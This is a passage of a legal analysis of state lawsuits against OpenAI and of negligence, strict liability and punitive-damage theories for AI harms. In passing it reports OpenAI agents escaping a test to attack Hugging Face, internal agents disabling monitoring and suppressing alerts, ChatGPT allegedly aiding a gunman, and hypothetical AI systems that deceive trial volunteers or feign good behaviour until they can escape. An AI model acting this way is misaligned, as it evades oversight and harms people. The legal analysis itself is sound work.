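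One of the incidents is a shooting at Florida State University in 2025 that killed two people and injured six. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman when the student union was busy and, minutes before the attack, how to operate the handgun. The nuisance claim covers violence like this, as well as self-harm, addiction and cognitive decline among users.

The warning that best fits these facts comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, where OpenAI wrote that the model might respond to unsafe input with "advice on committing crimes". Florida quotes this alongside Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world and his account of stockpiling guns and gold. Altman's words are far more striking, but they have almost no bearing on whether a chatbot might help a gunman.

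Florida relies directly on the risk of extinction in only one count, for defective design. Under one of the tests it uses, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and the state lists among the risks "the extinction of humanity", which it says the defendants acknowledge. This is probably the weakest use of a warning in any of the states' cases. Altman's 2015 warnings predate ChatGPT, so a jury would have to treat a fear about a future system as a defect in a present one. Florida does not need this argument, because it also pleads that the deaths and other injuries alone outweigh the benefits.

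The extinction warning is more useful to Florida when tied to an alleged broken promise. Citing a New Yorker investigation, the state alleges that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on a problem that could lead to "human extinction", then gave the team 1% or 2%. The state can prove this from the company's records without proving anything about extinction, since the warning matters only because it made the promise important.

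### The attempt to make Altman personally liable

Executives can be liable for a company's wrongful acts if they personally took part in or directed them, but not merely because they run the company. A Florida appeals court applied that rule to the trade practices act in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008). Florida names Altman in every count except fraudulent misrepresentation. It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The company allegedly tested the model for one week instead of months so that it could launch a day before Google.

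If Florida can prove that decision, it is stronger evidence than all of Altman's remarks about extinction, because it was an action he took on a product that people then used. The state would still have to connect the decision with injuries in Florida. It names five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", but neither of the men it links to killings in Florida is among them.

It is also unclear whether a Florida court has jurisdiction over Altman, who lives in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), Florida's supreme court held that the state's courts could not hear a negligence claim against the out-of-state head of the company that owned 7-Eleven, because he had acted only for the company and outside Florida. The rule has an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, which may be one reason Florida calls Altman's conduct "reckless and willful".

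California has named only the companies, but it also included 100 unnamed defendants, a routine practice in that state that lets a plaintiff add people later.

### Florida's motion and OpenAI's pause

On 28 September Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* indicates that Florida wants the order to cover Altman too. By the time of the request, the state could cite the Hugging Face attack, an attack on a coding service and attempted hacks of US government websites.

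Florida's lawyers called their request to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI rare because the defendants had "publicly endorsed it" and had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says OpenAI has admitted that it cannot regulate its own technology, according to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026). Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

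This argument is clever, but it overstates what OpenAI has agreed to. A company can sincerely want limits on the whole industry and still object to an order that binds it alone, and Pusateri, replying to California, asked for standards "for the entire industry". The motion also goes well beyond the June complaint, which is about a product on sale and does not mention escaped agents. Florida does have one link between the two, since it had already accused OpenAI of designing a dangerous product without adequate safety testing. A judge might accept that as a basis for ordering better tests of new models, but would probably want the state to add the July attack to its complaint first.

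After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. The pause does not necessarily defeat the request, because courts are wary of a defendant who stops voluntarily and remains free to start again.

OpenAI's other work continued during the pause. On 1 October it began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Early that month, according to Boone, it disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. About a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. In mid-November, California alleged that OpenAI was "currently developing" models drastically more advanced than those on the market. That is hard to reconcile with a broad halt, although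 a company can develop a model in other ways while training is paused. Boone's and Smalley's reports on California's suit mention no ruling on Florida's motion.

### The eight suits of 14 October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day. They filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and their complaints share long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also say that ChatGPT has encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and given dangerous medical advice, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI answered in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

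Very little of the states' litigation concerns catastrophe. The states raise the danger of agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, but only Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The states address catastrophic risk mainly by requesting a conditional bar on self-improving models.

That request has little connection to most of the allegations. If OpenAI misled parents about a chatbot, a judge could order it to correct its advertising, check users' ages and delete children's data. The same facts would much less clearly justify a ban on using AI to build better AI. Iowa has the best argument for one because it treats the testing of agents as a separate wrong, but even there the natural remedy would be safer testing.

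### What the states do not have to prove

A state avoids most problems with standing. California's attorney general sues on behalf of the public, so he does not have to show the financial loss or special injury that private plaintiffs must. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a suit that a public-interest law nonprofit filed against OpenAI on 29 September over the same attack. Hugging Face could easily show a loss from the attack, but a nonprofit suing under the Unfair Competition Law would have to explain what it lost.

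States can also win civil penalties without finding anyone who was harmed by believing a misleading statement. The amount depends on what counts as one violation. If a court counted only 80 losses of control, the maximum at $2,500 each would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted misleading messages to the public, the total could be enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The deception claim is therefore probably a bigger financial threat to OpenAI than the hacking is.

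A developer's warnings can help a state win penalties or increase them. Florida can seek up to $10,000 per wilful violation, and its statute counts a violation as wilful even if the defendant only "should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. California can win penalties without proving knowledge, but a judge must consider wilfulness when setting the amount.

States also have an advantage when they ask for an injunction. The California Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that if a statute authorises a public body to seek an injunction, and the body shows it will probably win, the court should presume that harm to the public outweighs harm to the defendant. Florida's courts similarly tend to presume irreparable harm when the government enforces a law. In California the defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would do it grave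 harm. OpenAI could probably show this if a state asked the court to halt all new models, but would be unlikely to if the state asked only that they be tested in a secure sandbox, so the presumption helps states most when they request modest orders.

Finally, a state can demand documents before it sues. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state had OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents before it filed its complaint, while the nonprofits had to build theirs largely from public statements.

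Even with these powers, the states must prove that OpenAI did something unlawful. California has to show that the company's practices were unfair, deceptive or an unreasonable interference with the public. Florida has to prove injury and causation for its ordinary damages claims, much as a private plaintiff would. A state that wanted to stop new models altogether would need much the same evidence about future systems as the nonprofits do.

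## Negligence: whether a known danger makes a developer careless

Someone injured by an AI system can sue the developer without waiting for a state official to act or a new AI statute to pass. Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must ordinarily take reasonable care to protect the people it endangers. Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence also covers much more than the special rules for defective products, which apply only to things a company sells or distributes. A company can be negligent in how it tests a model, guards it against theft or uses it in-house.

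In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (May 2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung imagined a model that writes a computer worm during a test, which then escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer would plausibly be liable under existing law. Two years later, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Plaintiffs have a harder case when a criminal misuses a released model, because someone other than the developer chose to do the harm.

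Suppose a developer releases a model without a safeguard that some of its competitors use. Someone with no scientific training uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 20,000 people, and the victims' families sue. This kind of misuse is no longer far-fetched. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

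### Duty: whether the developer owed the victims any care

The families have no contract with the developer, but the general duty of care does not require one. Their best precedent may be *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the anthrax letters of 2001. Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory handling material like anthrax owes the public reasonable care to keep it from people who would misuse it. The comparison is imperfect, since the developer released its model deliberately and most customers use it harmlessly.

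Courts have been more lenient with companies that sell ordinary goods with dangerous uses. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that a buyer has a driving licence, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have shielded gun makers from claims over foreseeable shootings. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has gone further, arguing that liability should attach to specific applications of a model and not to the model itself. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers have no duty regarding misuse, but he accepts that it is unclear how far that duty should extend.

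Courts sometimes find no duty of care even when the harm was foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that workers could foreseeably catch COVID-19 on the job and infect their families. It still held that employers owed those families no duty, because the number of claims would have put too heavy a burden on businesses and the courts. A developer sued over 20,000 deaths would probably cite that case. The victims' families could answer that a ruling against a handful of AI companies would burden society much less than one against every employer in California.

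### Breach and the Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand put the test for breach into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Since few precautions remove a risk completely, P in practice means the amount by which the precaution would have reduced the probability.

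Ramakrishnan uses invented figures that fit the hypothetical attack to discuss insolvency. The same figures also show how the formula works. The possible loss is $200 billion (20,000 deaths at $10 million each), and the risk starts at 2%.

| Safety programme | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost (B) | Expected loss avoided (P × L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
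| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Each step costs much less than the loss it avoids, so a developer that stopped at the basic programme would be careless. Jurors do not normally fill in a table like this. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. But lawyers on both sides can use the formula to explain why a precaution was or was not worth taking.

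With extinction, the numbers become enormous. If 8 billion lives are worth $10 million each, a round figure close to those that US agencies use when they assess safety rules, L is $80 quadrillion. A precaution that cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000, would be worth

$80 quadrillion × 0.0001 = $8 trillion.

That is more than ten times the $700 billion or so that large American technology companies planned to spend on AI in 2026.

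But this calculation would justify almost any precaution, including never training another model. It also depends on a tiny change in probability that nobody can measure. Suppose that delaying a model for a year would lead to 100,000 deaths that its medical benefits would have prevented. At $10 million per life, B is $1 trillion. The delay is justified if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, but not if it cuts the risk by 0.001 points, which would be worth only $800 billion. An expert witness could not honestly tell a jury which figure is right.

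### Why a plaintiff has to name a precaution

A developer's warning that AI might kill everyone indicates a very large loss (L) and, at best, a rough probability (P). It does not establish the burden of precaution (B), because it does not identify anything the company should have done differently. Without a specific precaution, a court has no burden to compare with the risk and cannot decide whether more care would have prevented the harm.

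The families in the hypothetical case could name several precautions, such as a filter that blocks dangerous biological questions, identity checks for users who need to ask them, or monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. Plaintiffs in existing cases already make similar arguments. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, accuses OpenAI of collecting extensive information about his suicidal thoughts while the chatbot continued to validate them.

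It is less clear what happens if no safeguard would have worked. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for this reason, argues that negligence law then has nothing to offer, because there is no reasonable precaution that the company left out. Ramakrishnan replies that the company could have chosen not to release the model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A British judge made the same point about cricket balls in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), saying that if a ground cannot be made safe enough, people should not play there. (The cricket club won, because the risk was very small.)

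Ramakrishnan is probably right about a particular model with a known and serious danger, but the argument is weaker against frontier AI development as a whole. When a plaintiff claims that merely making a type of product is negligent, American judges can rule that the maker owed no duty, on the ground that legislators should decide whether the industry may exist.

### Industry custom, safety frameworks and statutes

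A developer will usually defend itself by saying that it did what other developers do, which helps but is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboat owners were liable for lost cargo because their boats had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Most tugs lacked them, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo. Learned Hand, again the judge, wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new safety device.

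Falling below the industry's standard is more damaging. Van der Merwe and colleagues say courts generally treat this as strong evidence of negligence. In the hypothetical case, competitors used the missing safeguard, which shows that it was available and affordable.

A developer's own safety framework, the document that sets out which dangers it tests for and how it will respond, can be used in a similar way. If the developer promised to test for biological risks before every release and then skipped the test, the families can point to a specific precaution and have good evidence that the company considered it reasonable. Courts do not usually treat every breach of a company's own rules as negligence, because companies would then face less legal risk if they had no rules. Voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, are also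 evidence that a jury can accept or reject, so Kierans and colleagues overstate their effect in saying that they already "carry legal force" through negligence law.

Breaking a statute can be even stronger evidence of carelessness. Under a rule called negligence per se, California presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law, the breach caused the plaintiff's injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of injury. Lawyers described eight cases when they asked for the ChatGPT suits to be coordinated, and four of those cases rely on this rule, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

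SB 53, California's transparency law, could give the families a similar argument, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. A developer would answer that the legislature passed the law to inform the public and allowed only the attorney general to seek penalties. Even if the families won that point, the law leaves much of a framework's content to the developer, so the developer may have made few commitments that it could break.

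### Causation when a criminal carries out the attack

The families also have to show that the attack would have failed if the developer had been careful. If the attacker could have got the same help from a textbook or a competitor's model, the attack would probably have succeeded anyway. The families may also struggle to prove which model the attacker used. A company can keep records of each conversation when it runs a model on its own servers, but not when people download the model and run it themselves. Ramakrishnan notes the perverse result that releasing a model for download, which is riskier, can be harder to sue over.

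The families must link the harm to the careless part of the developer's conduct. If the developer's mistake was to skip a test, they must show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have acted on it. Judges sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The court reasoned that an overdose is wrongful because it makes such injuries more likely, so when one follows, a jury can infer that the overdose caused it. Courts also relaxed the requirement considerably for people with cancer caused by asbestos. The families could therefore expect some leniency if their evidence of carelessness was strong.

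The developer's other argument is that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. Today this mostly depends on whether the crime was foreseeable, and developers' own statements about misuse make it hard for them to deny that it was. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, also says that a crime does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made its conduct careless. This fits the hypothetical case well, since safeguards against biological misuse are meant to stop people who want to commit mass murder. But judges have some freedom in deciding what is foreseeable, and states may well disagree, as they have with guns.

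If an AI agent causes harm without a human criminal, its developer might argue that the agent acted autonomously. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the system. The developer is not automatically liable, and can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that another person was partly to blame. AB 316 would matter more in a case like the Hugging Face attack than in the hypothetical one, where the developer would blame the human attacker.

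### Damage: which losses count

Deaths and physical injuries clearly count as damage, but many other losses would not. If the outbreak closed restaurants across a state, their owners would probably recover nothing, because negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss. The California Supreme Court applied that rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), when businesses near a huge gas leak sued over lost customers. Courts are also reluctant to compensate emotional distress on its own. So even if the families won, the developer would pay for only part of the harm, and the award could still be more than it owned.

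### Ramakrishnan's two proposals and their limits

Ramakrishnan calls the gaps in what negligence law compensates "remedial black holes". Suppose a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human who did this would be liable for fraud, but the agent is not a legal person and the company did not intend the fraud. The customer's loss is purely financial, so negligence law may provide no remedy either.

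He proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. He cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let a charity sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who committed fraud. A developer is arguably more responsible than the bank because it made the agent rather than just hiring it. The proposal is narrow enough that developers would not have to pay for every financial loss or upset that involves AI.

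The other proposal would make carelessness easier to prove. Outsiders rarely know how a developer trained and tested a model, and many of the experts who could explain it have worked for the leading companies or depend on them for access. Under Ramakrishnan's "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff could get the case to a jury by showing only that the model behaved in a clearly unacceptable way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. The jury could then infer that the developer had been careless, or the developer might have to prove that it had not been. Courts already allow a similar inference for some accidents that do not normally happen without negligence.

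This would have helped the victims of an escaped agent, whose conduct would be a crime if a human did it. It would help less in the hypothetical attack, because a model that answers a biology question from a user who hides his purpose may be working as designed. The families would have a better case if the developer had trained the model to refuse such questions and it answered anyway.

Ramakrishnan does not think these changes would be enough. He concedes that the threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing dangers, and that it cannot properly deter harm too large for a company to pay for. A company already facing ruinous claims might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to pay them. In 2024 he argued in The Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better way to govern AI. He now thinks dangerous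 capabilities are emerging and developers urgently need independent oversight before harm occurs.

### Whether following standard practice is enough

The opposing view is that a developer following standard practice will usually escape liability. *The T. J. Hooper* was unusual because the radio was cheap and its benefit was obvious. A jury will find it much harder to fault a leading AI company for not running a test that none of its competitors had thought of, and the best expert witnesses will often come from those competitors. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) advises companies that thorough, documented safety testing will put them in a materially better position in court. Ramakrishnan himself suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early so that developers do not withhold useful features.

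This view is convincing for a careful company whose model causes harm in an unexpected way, but less so for a company that lags behind its competitors' precautions. The few frontier developers have different practices, so a plaintiff can often find one that took the precaution the defendant omitted. Practices also change quickly, so a safeguard that was unusual when a company released a model may be standard a year later, while the model is still on sale.

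The lawsuits over injuries linked to ChatGPT should eventually test both views. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases whose plaintiffs say the chatbot reinforced delusions, encouraged suicide or gave users information about how to harm themselves. In one of them, brought by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI argues that it tested the model thoroughly, including for mental health risks. It has not claimed that the behaviour was impossible to predict. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, published in January 2026, the court in that case had not yet decided duty, defect or causation.

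The most important early ruling came in a suit against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, over a teenager's suicide. The company argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the claims and that the plaintiff had not identified a legal duty. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead. The ruling treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, but did not extend this to everything the chatbot said. Accounts of the ruling differ. Mondaq says the judge left open whether a chatbot is a product, while Ramakrishnan and National Law Review say the judge decided that it is. The parties settled before a jury could decide whether the company had been careless.

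The closest real case to the hypothetical attack concerns the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a victim's widow responds that the First Amendment does not protect the company from the suit. A ruling on duty in that case would help predict how courts might treat a larger attack. OpenAI's argument is stronger if the court asks whether it could have identified this gunman than if the court asks whether it should have had safeguards against violent users in general.

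Courts may be more willing to act when a company knows of a danger involving a specific person. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that within days a judge ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required very little of the company.

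## Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance for harm no one could pay for

A developer can take every precaution its competitors take and still release a model that kills people. A jury might then find that the developer was not negligent, and the victims would get nothing. Gabriel Weil wants the developer to pay even in that case. He also wants courts to make it pay for risking catastrophes that did not happen, because nobody could collect the money after an actual catastrophe.

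### Weil's argument

Jurors in a negligence case usually consider only a few of the defendant's choices. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian with an SUV. Jurors consider whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects AI cases to go the same way. A company that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability when a criminal got round its safeguards, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were weak. Under strict liability, his dispute with Ramakrishnan over whether a release can itself be careless would not matter, since the developer would pay either way.

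Weil thinks this would also make models safer. Developers know more about their models than regulators or jurors do, and a company that expects to pay for every injury has a reason to look for precautions that nobody else has thought of. His example, in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, is a developer that waits six months for better tools to examine a model's internals.

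But strict liability, like negligence, can't make a company pay for the largest harms. Extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a smaller disaster might leave survivors but no working courts. Even if the courts survived, a company that had killed a million people would owe about $10 trillion, at $10 million per life, and would go bankrupt long before it paid. Such a company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster it risks would kill one million people or ten million. According to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters of this kind.

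Weil therefore proposes that courts collect the money earlier, after a smaller, related accident. Suppose a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. They would receive compensation for their injuries, plus punitive damages, which courts award beyond the victim's loss to punish and deter. He would set the punitive damages according to the risk that a system that would deceive people might have done something far worse.

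Weil uses the developers' own warnings to defend punitive damages for near misses. In 2024 Anthropic told California legislators that it preferred "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" to enforcement before any harm. Weil replied that Amodei had signed the statement on extinction, and that nobody could hold a company responsible after an extinction. If Anthropic believed both that AI posed this risk and that companies should be held responsible for the harm they cause, he argued, it should support such damages.

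### The rule on abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a mill owner whose new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. He had to pay even though he had not been careless himself. A similar American rule covers blasting and some uses of poisonous chemicals.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors for judges to weigh: the degree of risk, the size of the likely harm, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether the place is suitable, and how valuable the activity is to the community. The newer *Restatement (Third)* has only two conditions: the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A judge, not a jury, makes this decision.

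A plaintiff's first obstacle is that courts have generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell something dangerous rather than use it. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), in which Oregon's supreme court rejected a strict liability claim against a handgun maker because the danger came from misuse. A developer that releases a model to the public could rely on that reasoning. The reasoning would help a developer much less if its model escaped from an internal test, because the developer itself was using the model. The rule therefore fits the Hugging Face attack better than most injuries from released models.

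Common usage is harder to judge. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to more developers, including foreign ones, which would make them harder to call abnormal. Yet the number of companies could stay small for years. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), the California Supreme Court applied strict liability to a pest exterminator whose cyanide gas poisoned a man working in the building, partly because few people did that kind of fumigation. By that measure, training a frontier model is plainly uncommon. But the *Restatement (Third)* treats supplying electricity as common even when only one company does it, because the wires reach nearly every home. A developer could make the same argument about a popular chatbot, but not about an unreleased model it was testing for hacking ability.

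A legislature could avoid these problems by imposing strict liability for a few named capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could draw the line clearly. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but a model that finds flaws in complicated software, or in simple software, is a less clear case. He concludes that these are differences of degree, which negligence law already takes into account. His objection is good against a long list of capabilities but weaker against a short one, since legislators draw similar lines for explosives and poisons.

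### Whether warnings can show that care is not enough

Under either Restatement, a plaintiff has a stronger case for strict liability after showing that reasonable care would leave a serious danger. Developers' own statements can help show this. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic called AI safety "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". It also acknowledges in its prospectus that safeguards against weapons-related misuse might fail or that people might get round them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A judge could reasonably infer that a developer following best practice would still be taking a large risk.

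The inference is weaker when the warning is about a future system, as Hubinger's remark about superintelligence was.

Defendants can also cite *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable, reasoning that ordinary care would have prevented the leak and that negligence law was therefore adequate. OpenAI could make the same argument about the Hugging Face attack, using California's claim that a properly built and supervised test environment would have contained the agents. But this defence would be awkward, because OpenAI would be naming the precaution it failed to take. A developer that argues both that care is sufficient and that it was careful has to explain how the accident happened.

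### The punitive damages formula

In its simplest form, Weil's calculation is

D = (P × L) ÷ Q

where D is the punitive award, P is the probability of the uncompensable harm, L is the size of that harm and Q is the probability of the smaller accident. P × L is an expected loss, as in the Hand formula. The division by Q is there because the developer pays only if the smaller accident happens. If that occurs one time in 100, the developer has to pay 100 times the expected loss on that occasion for its average payment to match the danger it created.

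Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, again valued as a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a 1-in-100 chance of causing a related accident that does $100 million of damage. The expected loss from extinction is

$80 quadrillion × 0.000001 = $80 billion.

If the accident happens, the punitive award is

$80 billion ÷ 0.01 = $8 trillion.

The victims would receive their $100 million in ordinary compensation as well.

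A fuller version, which Weil sets out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the money among several plaintiffs:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award and N is the expected uncompensable harm, here $80 billion. CP is that plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halved the risk of this injury would also halve the risk of extinction, and 0.2 if they would cut the risk of extinction by only 10%. EA is the average of EP for all the injuries. If there is only one kind of accident, EP equals EA and the result is again $8 trillion.

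CT can be read in two ways, and the resulting awards differ a hundredfold. The expected harm in the example is $1 million, which is 1% of $100 million. But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, which is $100 million. That would reduce the award from $8 trillion to $80 billion, which a large developer might be able to pay. It would also defeat the purpose of the award, because a developer with a 1-in-100 chance of paying $80 billion expects to pay only 1% of the loss it risks. Weil's theory therefore implies the $8 trillion figure.

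The probabilities that developers have announced should not be used in the formula. Weil told AXRP that jurors should estimate the risk that a reasonable developer would have seen in training and deploying one particular system, not the overall chance that AI causes extinction. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is an estimate of that overall chance. If a jury used 10% in the example, the award would be $800 quadrillion, ten times the value it had placed on the human race.

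### The size of the award and the constitutional limits

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic Just Filed For An IPO That Could Hit $1 Trillion* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. An award of $8 trillion is more than eight times the valuation and about 60 times the money on hand. The plaintiffs might not get even the $131 billion, because federal law puts punitive damages behind ordinary creditors' claims when a bankrupt company is liquidated, and Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

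American courts would probably not uphold the award in any case. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court struck down punitive damages that were 500 times the plaintiff's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional, and that the limit might be one to one when the compensation is already substantial. The ratio in the example is 80,000 to one. A nine-to-one limit would allow $900 million in punitive damages, and a one-to-one limit would allow $100 million.

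Weil's best authority for his argument about near misses is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the court explained that the potential harm had to be harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury could not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for injuring other people. Someone suing after an AI accident could therefore count the risk of their own death but not the risk to the other 8 billion people.

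Strict liability alone would not justify punitive damages, because a plaintiff also has to show something like malice or recklessness. California requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety or did something similarly bad. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been responsible for that conduct. A warning from a chief executive such as Altman or Amodei would therefore help to meet the test more directly than one from a researcher.

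### Companies that cannot pay

Ramakrishnan argues that when an accident could bankrupt a company, strict liability can make it less careful than negligence would. Suppose the developer choosing between safety programmes in the hypothetical biological attack has only $5 billion in assets. Under strict liability, it cannot lose more than that. The advanced programme halves a 1% risk, which reduces the developer's expected losses by $25 million, but it costs $40 million more than the basic programme, so a selfish company would choose the basic one.

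Under negligence, the developer might escape liability if a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. That programme would then cost it $50 million in total, while the basic programme has an expected cost of $60 million (its $10 million price plus a 1% chance of losing $5 billion). Ramakrishnan also says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million. On his figures that incentive is far too small, because the company would still be better off with the basic programme and a 1% chance of bankruptcy.

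Weil proposes making developers pay smaller sums more often, through punitive damages for near misses. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, these damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable loss. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to 10 times that loss.

His proposal seems to suit catastrophic harm better than existential danger. If there were 1,000 near misses for every disaster that killed a million people, the award for each near miss would be $10 billion, which a frontier developer could probably pay. The extinction example assumes 10,000 near misses for every extinction, and the award is still $8 trillion. It would take about 83,000 near misses for every extinction to reduce the award to what Anthropic was worth in May.

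### Disasters without a near miss

An AI system that wanted to escape human control might behave well until it was confident of succeeding, so there might be no smaller accident to sue over. Weil accepts this and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

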